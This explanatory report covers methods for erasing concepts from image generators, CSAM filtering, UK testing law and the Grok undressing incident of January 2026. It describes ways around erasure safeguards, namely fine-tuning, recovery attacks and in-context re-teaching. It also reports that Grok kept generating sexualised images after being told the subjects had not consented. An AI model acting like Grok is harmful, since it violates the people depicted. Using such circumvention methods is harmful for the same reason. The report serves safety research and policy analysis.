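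Glasses are an imperfect proxy for sexual conduct. They are simpler, and a picture of somebody wearing them always includes a face, so a model might combine children with sexual content more or less readily than with glasses. The researchers also left glasses in the training data, so they did not test the effect of removing both children and adult sexual content. Removing both would probably make direct misuse harder, but the Sprigatito result suggests that fine-tuning could still restore what was removed.

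### Playgrounds and mothers

Removing images of children from the training data also affects what else a model can generate, because those images contain other things. After filtering, the model trained on LAION-Face was worse at generating playgrounds. Every image in LAION-Face contains a face, and the faces in playgrounds mostly belong to children, so the filter probably removed most of the playground images. The model trained on CC3M did not have this problem, since more than half of the images in CC3M contain no people.

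Unexpectedly, filtered models sometimes produced mothers more easily than unfiltered ones, perhaps because having fewer children in the pictures made the concept simpler to learn. However, the mothers looked older, and on LAION-Face, women and mothers were more often shown in paintings or other stylised images. Creţu and colleagues then tried detectors with fewer false alarms, which fixed some of the problems on LAION-Face but caused new ones on CC3M, where playgrounds became harder to produce and mothers more stylised.

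A developer who had to choose between preventing CSAM and generating good pictures of playgrounds should prevent CSAM. But while essentially all CSAM is harmful, the filter acts on pictures of children in general, and only a tiny share of those are harmful. A method that removed only the combination of children and sexual content would avoid most of the damage to harmless pictures.

### Erasing a combination and keeping its parts

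Such a method exists, at least for milder subjects. In *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, Nie, Yao and colleagues (2025) observe that harmless concepts can combine into an unwanted theme. For example, "kids", "drink" and "wine" are each unobjectionable, but together they depict underage drinking. Their method, CoGFD, fine-tunes a trained model so that it stops producing the combination but can still draw children and wine separately.

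The method first identifies which combinations of concepts to erase. The same theme can be worded in many ways, so erasing "kids drink wine" may leave "boys drink beer" untouched. One language model lists related combinations and breaks each into its concepts, and a second reviews the list and flags errors for correction. The resulting graph records which combinations mean the same thing, which include others, and which concepts make up each one.

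The fine-tuning then relies on a feature of how diffusion models work. The early denoising steps settle the main structures in a picture, and the later ones fill in detail. CoGFD compares the model under edit with a frozen copy of the original during the early steps only. Let *D* be the distance between the two models' noise estimates for a given prompt. Training reduces

*loss = w × exp(−D for the combination) + (1 − w) × exp(total D for the separate parts)*

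where *w*, a number between 0 and 1, sets the balance. The first term shrinks as the edited model departs from the original on "kids drink wine". The second stays small only if the edited model still matches the original on "kids" and on "wine". The model therefore learns to stop putting the parts together, without forgetting any of them.

Nie and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.5 using the CLIP score, a standard measure of how well a picture matches its prompt. The score fell from 33.1 to 22.4 for the erased combinations, but only from 31.4 to 29.8 for their separate parts. Applying the training to the early steps was essential. When the researchers applied it to the final quarter of the denoising process instead, the score for the combinations fell only to 31.0.

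They also assembled ten sensitive themes, such as underage smoking and weapons in schools, with 100 combinations for each. For each theme they erased one combination, generated 495 pictures from the other 99, and had people check them. CoGFD left fewer inappropriate pictures than five other methods on every theme. They then erased pairings of an object and a painting style, such as a cat in a sketch style, and checked whether the model could still draw the object in other styles. A classifier recognised the object in 93.7% of CoGFD's pictures, compared with 98.8% before erasure and between 47.5% and 91.6% for the other methods.

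CoGFD is the best technical response to the trade-off that Creţu and colleagues found, and in principle it fits CSAM well, since both components are visible. But none of the ten themes is sexual, and the main experiments test the model right after erasure, not after retraining. There is good reason to doubt that the erasure would survive retraining, because CoGFD deliberately leaves both components in the weights, and Creţu and colleagues restored a combination even when one component had never been in them. The method looks more promising as an extra safeguard in a hosted service than as protection for an open-weight model.

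Combination erasure can prevent harms that consist of visible things appearing together, but not harms that depend on a lack of consent. Nie and colleagues define a combination as *c₁ ∧ c₂ ∧ … ∧ cₖ*, where *∧* means "and" and each *c* is an object, attribute or style within an image. To erase "a nude picture of a real woman who did not agree", a developer would need a *c* for "did not agree", and no arrangement of pixels corresponds to that. Even a picture of her signing a consent form wouldn't prove that she had agreed.

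The harm in some of the ten themes also depends on how the image is used. A picture of teenagers drinking might glamorise alcohol, or it might appear on a health poster that warns against it. Another theme is Muslims drinking alcohol, but a person's religion isn't visible, and the offence depends largely on who shows the picture and why. CoGFD can suppress these images, but doing so also prevents their innocent uses.

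### Testing models lawfully

Creţu and colleagues studied glasses as a substitute because the law prevented them from studying sexual images of children. Developers have faced the same obstacle. In the UK, making an indecent pseudo-photograph of a child is a crime even when the purpose is to check a safeguard. The *Exception for criminal proceedings, investigations etc* protects the intelligence services and people who need to make one to prevent or investigate crime, but it gives no general permission for safety research. The UK Government's November 2025 *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* acknowledges that companies were either unable to test their models for this material or took a significant legal risk if they did.

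The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law in April 2026, lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to the relevant offences. The tests may examine whether somebody built or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, or whether it can be used for that purpose. Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, suspend or withdraw it, charge fees, and make breaches punishable by a fine.

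An earlier draft covered only tools for making child abuse images. The final version also covers extreme pornography and sexual images of adults made or shared without consent. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies*, Hanson (2025) presented this change as a protection for women and girls in particular. The government named the IWF as a possible tester when it announced the plan, according to MLex's *AI developers to face new UK testing rules* (2025).

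This power has been in force since 29 June 2026, but testers are not protected until ministers make regulations and the testers are authorised. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations before ministers can make them. The power provides for a defence for people who test but does not require anyone to do so.

Authorised tests would replace the proxy with direct evidence, though they could show that a model is dangerous more easily than that it is safe. A single forbidden image proves that the model can produce one. If 3,000 attempts produce none, the tester can be 95% confident only that *r* is below about 0.1%, and only for the kinds of prompt tested. That limit is far above one in 21 million, but a test of this size would still be enough to compare two safeguards or to discover that an update had broken one.

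Testing does not stop people from retraining an open-weight model at home. For them, the Act creates a separate offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool for creating child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. A tool can be a program, a service or a file, so the offence can cover fine-tuned weights. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland it also covers tools for making non-photographic prohibited images, while the Scottish version covers only tools for making photographs and pseudo-photographs. None of the three versions was in force in August 2026.

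The UK Government says in its factsheet that the offence targets offenders who optimise models for abuse, not ordinary AI developers. It describes a webpage the IWF found that linked to models adapted to the likenesses of 128 named victims. No data filter could have prevented those adaptations once the original weights were public. A criminal offence still allows the prosecution of people who make and sell the adapted models, if the police can find them.

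Developers who run their own services may also face duties under the Online Safety Act, the UK's main law on harmful online content. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers extend that law to services that generate illegal material with AI. The government must report to Parliament on its progress by 31 December 2026, unless it presents draft regulations before then.

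## Erasing a named person from a model

A sexual image of a child is harmful whatever the circumstances, but whether a picture of a recognisable adult is harmful usually depends on how it was made and used. Taylor Swift's likeness is a concept, so a developer can try to erase it from a model, but a picture of her doesn't show whether she agreed to it or whether someone plans to use it in a fake advertisement. Celebrity erasure therefore tests how much changing a model's weights can reduce harm to a particular person. Swift is a convenient example because two research teams have tried to erase her likeness.

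### Three ways to remove a name

In 2023, Gandikota and colleagues introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which fine-tunes a model to move away from a concept when a prompt names it. ESD turns classifier-free guidance around. Instead of exaggerating the difference that the prompt makes to the noise estimate, it trains the model on a target that subtracts that difference:

*target = ε₀(xₜ, t) − η × [ε₀(xₜ, c, t) − ε₀(xₜ, t)]*

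*loss = ‖ε(xₜ, c, t) − target‖²*

Here *xₜ* is the partly denoised latent at step *t*, and *c* is the prompt, "Taylor Swift". The function *ε₀* is the noise estimate from a frozen copy of the original model, and *ε* is the estimate from the copy being trained. The number *η* sets the strength of the erasure. Suppose that for one number in the latent, the original model estimates the noise as 2.0 without a prompt and 2.6 with Swift's name. With *η* at 1, the training target is 2.0 − (2.6 − 2.0) = 1.4. The developer needs no photographs of Swift, because both estimates come from the original model.

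Unified Concept Editing (UCE), from 2024, replaces the training with a single calculation. It changes matrices in the cross-attention layers, which connect the words of a prompt to regions of the picture. Let *W₀* be one of these matrices before the edit and *W* the same matrix afterwards. Let *e* be the list of numbers that represents a name to erase, *a* the list for a harmless substitute such as "a woman", and *p* the list for a concept to keep. UCE finds the *W* that minimises

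*Σ‖We − W₀a‖² + Σ‖Wp − W₀p‖²*

The first sum is small when the model responds to Swift's name as it used to respond to "a woman". The second is small when its response to the concepts on the keep list hasn't changed. Because both sums are quadratic in *W*, setting the derivative to zero gives the answer directly:

*W = (ΣW₀aeᵀ + ΣW₀ppᵀ)(Σeeᵀ + Σppᵀ)⁻¹*

The raised *T* turns a column of numbers into a row, and the raised −1 marks a matrix inverse. A name that isn't on the keep list isn't protected. In the simplest case, where the keep list is empty, the smallest edit that erases Swift also changes the model's response to every other name, in proportion to how similar that name's representation is to Swift's. A name with a similarity of 0.6, where 1 means identical, receives 60% of the change.

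MACE (mass concept erasure), also from 2024, targets many concepts at once, such as a list of celebrities. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds on MACE and explains its main steps. Segmentation software first marks the part of a sample image that shows the person. MACE then fine-tunes the model to reduce *‖A ⊙ M‖²*, where *A* is a map of how strongly the person's name influences each part of the picture, *M* is 1 inside the marked area and 0 outside it, and *⊙* multiplies the two position by position. As a result, the name loses its influence over the face. MACE trains a small add-on to the model's weights for each celebrity, then merges the add-ons. The merged weights should respond to each erased name as that name's add-on would, and to everything else as the original model would.

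### One celebrity at a time

These methods work well on a single famous person. Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, with ten celebrities among their 33 targets. For each celebrity, they wrote about 10,000 varied prompts and checked the images with a face detector. The unedited model produced a recognisable picture of the celebrity 62.8% of the time. That average rate fell to 8.5% after ESD, 0.2% after MACE and 0.1% after UCE. UCE took less than a minute on one graphics processor, while ESD and MACE each took about two hours.

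Celebrities are easier to erase than nudity, violence and disturbing content. On prompts for such content, the unedited model produced it in 64.7% of images, and even the most effective method only reduced that to 27.2%. UCE, which had almost eliminated the celebrities, left it at 60.3%. A celebrity usually has one well-known name, but many different words can lead to this content, which Moon and colleagues suspect makes it harder to erase.

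The edited models also kept most of the rest of the scene. If a prompt put a celebrity on a velvet couch, they would typically still draw the couch, with somebody else on it. Models edited with UCE drew 57.6% of the other things the prompts mentioned, and models edited with ESD drew 53.9%, compared with 55.5% for the unedited model.

Erasure did more damage to related concepts. For each celebrity, the researchers picked the 100 dictionary terms closest to the name according to CLIP, a model that measures how similar words and pictures are, and generated ten images of each. The unedited model drew the right thing in 48.2% of the images. That fell to 37.1% after UCE, 24.1% after MACE and 20.4% after ESD. With Swift erased, UCE's model still drew Hillary Clinton correctly in eight images out of ten, as before, but ESD's did so in five and MACE's in one. For "a rapper", the number of correct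 images fell from ten out of ten to six with UCE, five with ESD and two with MACE. Ten images are too few for a precise comparison, but erasing Swift with MACE clearly damaged other concepts too.

### Ten or thirty at once

A developer who erased Swift would presumably do the same for other celebrities who wanted it, and the damage accumulates. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Concept is More Than a Word*, erased ten celebrities together and checked the effect on 15 others. An AI model compared each picture with the real person and rated the resemblance, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100. After UCE, the erased celebrities scored 4.5, but the 15 others scored only 31.4. A method called ACE preserved the others much better, at 76.7, but left the erased celebrities at 29.5.

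Pham and colleagues argue that targeting a bare name is part of the problem. People can refer to Barack Obama without using his name, and his name also has much in common with other people's names. They instead train on prompts that put the name in many everyday situations, such as "Henry Cavill waving", and pair each prompt with the same situation involving "a man". The model can then learn to remove Cavill but keep the waving.

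With ESD, this improved both erasure and preservation. The erased celebrities' score fell from 11.8 to 5.5, and the others' rose from 31.7 to 46.2. With ACE, the erased celebrities' score fell from 29.5 to 13.5, while the others' dropped only slightly, to 75.1. The version for UCE lowered the others' score from 31.4 to 24.4, although Pham and colleagues say that their approach consistently improves both erasure and preservation. The approach looks useful, but it doesn't remove the trade-off between the two.

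In a larger erasure, Tu and colleagues removed 30 celebrities, 30 kinds of object and four pornographic concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 at once, then tested the model on 100 other celebrities and 100 other objects. They had noticed that models became worse at drawing any person as more celebrities were erased. Celebrities' faces consist largely of features that all faces share, so repeated erasure degrades those features too.

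Their solution is to treat the celebrities as a group with a common parent concept, "person", and to protect that concept. A single add-on for the whole group changes a layer's output from *Wh* to *Wh + ABh*, where *h* is the layer's input and *A* and *B* are two small matrices. The researchers choose *B* in advance so that *Bh* is close to zero when *h* comes from a description of a person in general, and they train only *A*. The output for "person" therefore stays close to *Wh* whatever *A* becomes. Training *A* can still change the output for a celebrity's name, because the name contains information beyond "person".

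| Method | Erased celebrities still recognised | Other celebrities still recognised |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 1.7% | 3.4% |
| UCE | 9.9% | 73.6% |
| MACE | 6.3% | 78.5% |
| Tu and colleagues | 7.5% | 83.4% |

ESD, which was designed to erase one concept at a time, left the model unable to depict nearly everybody. The new method left slightly more of the erased celebrities recognisable than MACE did, so its advantage is in preserving what was not meant to be erased. At a 7.5% chance per attempt, nine attempts still give a slightly better than even chance of at least one recognisable picture.

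Evidence from objects suggests that erasing "celebrities" as a class, instead of listing them, wouldn't work. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, tested six methods with 5,056 prompts about 79 everyday objects. When they erased a broad category such as "vehicle", the models usually still drew its members, such as cars. In eight of the 11 categories, members appeared in roughly 80% or more of the images.

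Erasure considerably damaged concepts that the models should have kept. The unedited model drew these correctly in about 92% of images, compared with between 53% and 67% for the edited models, and accuracy fell most for the concepts closest to the erased one. Erasing "blue couch", for instance, made models unable to draw a blue chair. When a prompt described an erased object and a second object, the second took on the first one's colour, size or material in more than half of the images, up from 35% before erasure. Saha and colleagues left people out of their benchmark, so it is unclear whether an erased singer's hair or costume would appear on someone else in the picture.

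### Whether the person has gone

When a prompt for Swift produces an image of someone else, the model may have lost the ability to generate her face, or it may still have that ability but be guided away from her by the erasure. Lu and colleagues call the first outcome *destruction-based removal* and the second *guidance-based avoidance*. ESD and UCE behave like avoidance, and a systematic search recovered most of the concepts erased with UCE, an editing-based method.

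To see the difference, the researchers gradually increased the strength of each erasure and examined what the models generated in place of the erased concept. Methods that directly lower the probability of the concept tended to settle on one consistent replacement, perhaps the closest one the model could still generate. ESD produced more varied, unrelated images, which suggests that the prompt had stopped guiding the model. None of these experiments involved erasing a person.

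In *VisualErase*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the missing test on a person, using Swift. They argue that earlier methods mostly change the link between words and pictures and leave the model able to draw the face. Their own method works on the pictures. They used editing software to replace Swift's face in each of 50 images with an invented one that had the same pose, expression and lighting, and left the rest of the image unchanged.

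The training then makes the model turn Swift's images into their edited counterparts. Let *z* be the latent of an image of Swift and *z′* the latent of its counterpart. The software mixes *z* with random noise *n* to get *az + bn*, where *a* and *b* set the proportions. In ordinary training, the correct answer for the denoiser would be *n*. VisualErase uses a different answer, which simplifies to

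*target = n + (a / b) × (z − z′)*

The extra term is the difference between Swift's face and the invented one. The model learns, both with and without a prompt, to treat that difference as noise and subtract it. When the researchers used the same method to erase Van Gogh's style, training only with prompts left it recoverable in 66% of cases in the hardest test. Adding the training without prompts reduced this to zero.

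On ordinary prompts, the original model drew Swift every time. ESD reduced that to 38%. VisualErase reduced it to zero, as did STEREO, the aggressive method that Lu and colleagues had found hard to defeat with text. Xiang and colleagues then ran seven tests that try to bring an erased concept back. With ESD, Swift returned in up to 98% of attempts. STEREO blocked her completely in the six tests that work through text or its numerical form, but she returned in 94% of attempts in the seventh, which uses no text. VisualErase held that figure to 6%, and its worst result in any test was 8%. Even 8% is probably too high, because the face detector counted pictures in which they could see no resemblance to her.

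Moon and colleagues had better results with ESD. In their recovery test, fewer than 5% of images showed the erased celebrity, whichever of the seven methods they used. The two teams seem to have used versions of ESD that differed in strength, since Swift already appeared in 38% of Xiang and colleagues' images with ordinary prompts. The gap is still a reason not to trust a single test, and STEREO would have passed as a perfect erasure if the researchers had stopped after six tests.

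VisualErase is the best evidence so far that a developer can remove a famous face from a model and not just block the name. But Xiang and colleagues measured its side effects with general captions of everyday scenes, on which it did about as well as the original model. They did not test other singers or other blonde women, the people Moon and colleagues' results give most reason to worry about. They also erased only one person, so it is too early to say how well the method would work for thirty.

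### What else disappears with Taylor Swift

Suppose a developer erases Swift from a model perfectly, without affecting its ability to draw anyone else. The model can no longer draw her for people who want to humiliate her or defraud her fans, but it also can't draw her for any other user.

| Picture of Swift | Harmful use | Harmless use |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a saucepan | A fake advert that takes buyers' money | An advert she approved |
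| Outside a polling station | False news that she has backed a candidate | A labelled illustration for an article on celebrity endorsements |
| On a throne made of concert tickets | A "leaked photograph" meant to embarrass her | A cartoon about ticket prices |
| Nude | A sexual deepfake | A picture she agreed to |

In the first three rows, the harmless uses are common and some of them matter. Political and social satire depends on recognisable people, and a cartoon about ticket prices doesn't work if readers can't recognise the woman on the throne. In the first row, erasing Swift also prevents an agency that works for her from using the model to prepare her campaign.

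The last row is different because few people who ask for nude pictures of Swift are likely to have her permission. By the earlier calculation, removing all such pictures would therefore block very little legitimate use. For sexual deepfakes of famous people, erasing the combination of person and nudity is more precise than erasing the person, because the model could still depict them in other ways. Nie and colleagues' method for erasing combinations suits this pair because Swift's face and nudity are both visible. But nudity has proved much harder to erase than faces, so a developer would need to test the method.

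No similar combination exists for the fake advert, because the fraudster will probably make it look as much like an approved one as possible.

Erasing Swift may be worth it, even though it blocks harmless uses too, if abuse is frequent and the harmless users have good substitutes. Satirists and news illustrators, for example, can draw her or edit a press photograph. The case for erasure is strongest for an open-weight model, where a user can simply leave out any filter. But fraudsters have the same substitutes. Photographs of Swift are everywhere, and anyone can upload one to an image editor or use a few to teach her face to an open-weight model. Erasure is therefore most effective against casual abuse by people who would type her name and give up if it didn't work.

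### People the model never knew

For most people, there is nothing to erase, because the model never learned to connect their names with their faces. Stable Diffusion could already draw every celebrity in Tu and colleagues' experiment, and a face detector could already identify them, so the results provide little evidence about anyone else.

ESD's formula shows what would happen if a developer tried to erase the neighbour in the car-crash example anyway. The term in square brackets is the difference that the name makes to the noise estimate. For Swift, that difference contains her face, but the model does not connect the neighbour's name to a particular person, so the difference contains only what the name suggests, such as a sex, a nationality or a rough age. Subtracting it would make the model slightly worse at drawing people of that description without protecting the neighbour.

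A neighbour is at risk mainly from people who upload her photograph to an image editor or fine-tune a model on several photographs of her, rather than from people who type her name into a prompt. If she demands that a company permanently block sexual pictures of her, the company needs a safeguard that examines uploaded photographs.

A local politician or a minor actor, less famous than Swift but better known than the neighbour, may have appeared in the training data often enough for the model to produce a vague likeness. Erasure could help them a little, but an abuser would get a better result by starting from a photograph than by relying on that likeness.

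### Erasing people on request

A developer cannot tell from a name or a face whether the person objects, so a fair scheme would have to let people apply for erasure. The developer would first have to check that the applicant is the person to be erased or their representative. A matching name is weak evidence because many people share names, and a private individual called Emma Watson has no claim over pictures of the actor.

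Next, the developer would have to check whether the model can draw the applicant, and later confirm that it no longer can. Both checks require a way to recognise the applicant's face. Researchers use a detector that recognises a fixed list of celebrities. For anyone else, the developer would need to collect reference photographs and build a detector from them, and would then hold a database of the faces of people who had asked to be erased from the model.

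A single edit takes little computing time, from a few seconds to a couple of hours with most of the methods that Moon and colleagues timed. The bigger problem is that damage to the model's images of other people accumulates as more names are erased. Tu and colleagues found that, with several earlier methods, the model failed to draw a coherent person after thirty names were erased, and a public scheme could attract thousands of applicants. Requests would also arrive one by one. Saha and colleagues found that erasing many variants of an object one after another worked better than erasing them all together, which is mildly encouraging. But they erased variants of a single thing, such as red couches and large couches, and not separate people, where the model must still be able to draw similar people after each erasure.

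The developer would have to repeat the erasure for every new model, and keep an unedited copy in case an applicant changed her mind or licensed her likeness. A company that runs its own service can avoid most of this with a filter. It can honour a public figure's opt-out by adding her name to a list, and make an exception for a use she has approved. A developer who releases the weights can't rely on a filter, whereas erasure stays in the file that people download. But erasure covers only those who applied before the release, and anyone with a copy of an earlier version can still use it to draw them.

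## Grok and the undressing of uploaded photographs

An image editor can harm people whose faces it never learned, because the user supplies the photograph. In January 2026 this happened on a huge scale on X, the social network owned by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. Users had xAI's chatbot, Grok, undress women and children in photographs and post the results publicly.

### From a new feature to a flood

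People began using Grok to undress people in photographs around 29 December 2025, when X users learned that they could now modify photos already posted on the platform, according to PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non consensual nude images*, which draws on a later court judgment. Users sent a short request to Grok's public X account, which posted the edited picture where anyone could see it. An AFP report carried by LexisNexis gives "put her in a bikini" and "remove her clothes" as typical requests.

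On 31 December Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, and interest surged. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between then and 8 January, about fourteen times as many as in the nine days before. Some of the women pictured were actresses, musicians or influencers, but others seemed to be ordinary users of X. According to Futurism, one trend was to put women in swastika bikinis, and one of the women targeted was a Jewish Holocaust survivor.

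X first limited the feature to paying users, on 8 or 9 January (sources differ). The number of images fell sharply, but subscribers could still undress anyone, and Futurism noted that Grok's website did it for free. On 14 January X introduced a stricter rule. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* reports that Grok on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The rule did not cover Grok's app and website, where users could still make sexual pictures in private.

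By late January, Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had opened investigations, and several countries had banned Grok. A national ban is a blunt remedy because it also cuts off people who use Grok for harmless tasks, such as writing emails.

In early February, after the January restrictions, Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people, even when users warned it that those people had not consented, according to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026). In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that a WIRED investigation had found such pictures still on Grok's platform. xAI took down the ones WIRED had found. Because the June report is about hosted pictures, it is weaker evidence of what Grok would still generate by then.

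### Three million pictures and an unknown number of victims

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok posted in the 11 days from 29 December. With the help of an AI tool, it classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised. CCDH scaled this up to estimate that Grok had posted 3,002,712 sexualised images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. In the sample, 101 of the sexualised images seemed to show children, which scales to about 23,000. Chance adds an error of only about 1% to the sexualised total. The estimate for children is based on just 101 cases, so the true number could easily be anywhere from 19,000 to 28,000, even if CCDH judged every picture correctly.

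Conger and colleagues ran two AI models over 525,000 images from the first week of January, one to find images of women and the other to judge whether those images were sexual. The journalists then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of Grok's images, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million, were sexualised images of women. The two estimates are compatible because the newspaper counted only women and aimed to be conservative, while CCDH also counted men and children and used a broad definition. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, that definition included anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing.

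CCDH did not examine the prompts or the original photographs, so neither figure is a count of people wronged. According to The Independent, CCDH said it could not tell which pictures were edits, whether the originals were already sexualised, or whether the people in them had consented.

Musk's picture of himself fits CCDH's definition because it shows a person in swimwear, but he published it himself. A few days later a woman found a sexualised picture of herself and wrote, "I didn't give you my permission". A classifier that receives only the two pictures has to put them in the same category. In the notation used earlier, CCDH measured *L(x)*, a property of images, but much of the public debate treated the result as *H(x, k)*, the number of harms.

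Even so, the harm must have been enormous. If only one in ten of the pictures that CCDH counted was made without consent, that would still be 300,000 pictures in 11 days. For comparison, Conger and colleagues note that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

The count of children is more informative about harm, because a child cannot consent to a sexual image. But CCDH's category includes children in swimwear, and not all such pictures meet the legal definition of CSAM. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, nonetheless writes that Grok generated at least 23,000 CSAM images. In one case from the sample, a user had Grok turn a girl's "before-school selfie" into a picture of her in a bikini. Doing that to a child is abusive, whether or not the picture is legally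 CSAM. The picture was still on X on 15 January, as were 28 of the other 100 pictures of children in the sample.

### The face arrives with the request

Erasing identities from Grok's weights would have done little to protect these women and children, famous or not, because Grok got their faces from the uploaded photographs. A developer could make the editor unable to reproduce any face it is given, but few people would want to use it, since they expect to recognise themselves in an edited photograph.

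*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point about language models. They can carry out a task from a description in the prompt, even if the task was not in their training data, an ability called in-context learning. The paper illustrates the consequences with a model that has learned six properties: ears, eyes, a tail, being big, being striped and galloping. A cat has ears, eyes and a tail. A tiger is a cat that is big and striped. A zebra is big and striped and gallops.

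Suppose a developer removes "tiger" perfectly. A user can then explain in the prompt that there is a kind of cat that is big and striped, and the model can reason about tigers again. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove "big" and "striped" too, and the model would lose zebras. If *M* is the original model and *M̂* the one after unlearning, the user's aim is a prompt for which

*M̂(prompt + x) ≈ M(x)*

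where *x* is a question about the removed subject. A better unlearning method wouldn't help, because the trick works just as well on a model that never saw a tiger in training. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter what goes into a model and what comes out. They expect such filters to have limits of their own, partly because the meaning of a request depends on its context.

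Their argument applies even more strongly to image editors when the concept is a face. The user of a language model has to describe the tiger well enough for the model to piece it together, while the user of an editor only has to attach a picture. The argument doesn't automatically extend to bodies, because a photograph of a clothed woman doesn't show her naked, and the editor has to invent what her clothes cover from what it learned about bodies in training. A developer who can't erase the woman can therefore still try to erase nudity from the model. An editor that accepts several pictures at once might weaken even that defence, because the user could attach a nude photograph of someone else.

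### Four possible remedies

| Remedy | Harmful edits that get through | Harmless pictures lost |
|---|---|---|
| Erase nudity from the weights | Bikinis, leotards and sexual poses | Nudes in art and medicine |
| Refuse all edits of real people | Those where the software fails to notice a real person | Nearly all edits of portraits and family photographs |
| Refuse sexual edits of uploaded people | Those that fall just short of the definition of "sexual" | Sexual pictures that their subjects wanted |
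| Match faces against a register | Those of people who haven't registered | Edits of people whom the software mistakes for someone on the register |

Erasing nudity can cost less than one might fear. Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Erasure or Erosion?*, compared 17 methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They first used 200 prompts that lead to nudity and measured how often each method prevented it. Then they rewrote the prompts to be harmless, so that "a naked man" became "a man", and had software score how well the new pictures matched. They also tested composition, which includes giving each object the right colour, putting objects in the right places and drawing the right number of them. These are some of the results, with the last two columns showing the change from the original model:

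| Method | Nudity prevented | Match to harmless prompts | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResAlign-u | 100% | −11.4% | −2.8% |
| ACE | 99.5% | −14.7% | 0.0% |
| UCE | 93.5% | −1.8% | +1.2% |
| ESD | 93.0% | −9.2% | −10.5% |
| MACE | 89.5% | −36.6% | −16.6% |
| SPM | 59.0% | −2.9% | +0.4% |
| EraseDiff | 100% | −92.7% | −83.7% |

EraseDiff prevented all nudity, but it did so by ruining the model. Komaei Koma and colleagues emphasise a trade-off between erasing a concept thoroughly and preserving the model's other skills, but their figures suggest that the choice of method matters at least as much. MACE, for instance, did worse than UCE on all three measures. The averages also hide some damage. ACE left the overall composition score unchanged but made the model 31% worse at placing objects in relation to each other, and UCE made it 22% worse.

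The results for nudity are probably too optimistic for a service like Grok. A method that passes all 200 prompts could still fail up to about 1.5% of the time, which is a lot when users request millions of pictures. Komaei Koma and colleagues didn't report any systematic attempts to make the model produce nudity again. UCE also did much worse in Moon and colleagues' test, which included violence and disturbing content.

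A more basic problem is that many of the pictures on X weren't nudes. Users asked for bikinis, and CCDH also found images of women wearing only transparent tape or dental floss. To prevent all of these pictures by changing the weights, a developer would have to erase swimwear and underwear as well, which would make the model useless to a swimwear shop. Preventing the swastika bikinis would also require erasing swastikas, which would affect pictures for history lessons.

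Refusing every edit of a real person would stop all of these pictures without anyone having to define "sexual", but it would also stop users from brightening a wedding photograph or removing a stranger from a holiday snap. Whether that trade-off is justified depends on the share of pictures that are harmful, which was very high in early January. If half the pictures that CCDH classed as sexualised lacked consent, roughly a third of everything Grok posted was harmful, and a complete refusal would have blocked about two harmless pictures for each harmful one. On those figures, xAI should have switched the editor off until it had a better safeguard. In an ordinary month, when far more people are editing their own photographs, a complete refusal would be hard to justify.

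Refusing only sexual edits of people in uploaded photographs is more precise, and X's rule of 14 January was a version of this. The system has to check whether the upload shows a real person, whether the prompt asks for something sexual, and whether the finished picture is sexual, since a model may add sexual content that nobody asked for. The rule also blocks people who want sexual edits of their own pictures, but they probably make few of these requests.

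The failures after 14 January were mostly due to gaps in the rules rather than the difficulty of knowing who had consented. X's definition allowed leotards, the rule didn't cover the app or the website, and xAI said it blocked pictures of people in revealing clothing "where it's illegal", which left users elsewhere free to make them. Information about context also helps only if the developer has built a rule that uses it. In the cases Reuters described, users told Grok that the subjects had not agreed, and Grok produced the pictures anyway.

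X also knew which account had posted a photograph and which account wanted it changed, so it could have let users edit only the pictures they had posted themselves. Someone could get around this by saving a stranger's photograph and posting it again, and the person who posts a photograph isn't always the person in it. But the rule would have made casual abuse harder and still allowed most ordinary editing.

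A consent register of the kind described earlier would take account of what each person wants, but few ordinary users would sign up before anything had happened to them. The system would also have to compare every uploaded face with the register, and a large register produces false matches. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons, and the register contains a million faces. The chance that an unregistered person matches at least one of them is

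*1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%*

Besides, women who had just seen what Grok did with their photographs might not want to send xAI another one.

Most of these problems shrink if the system refuses to make sexual edits of anyone by default and uses a register only for exceptions. Nobody then has to sign up to be protected, and the register lists only the few people who want such pictures of themselves. For a service that a company hosts itself, this combination looks better than any of the four remedies alone. Erasing nudity could serve as a backup for pictures that get past the checks.

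### Jess Asato's claim

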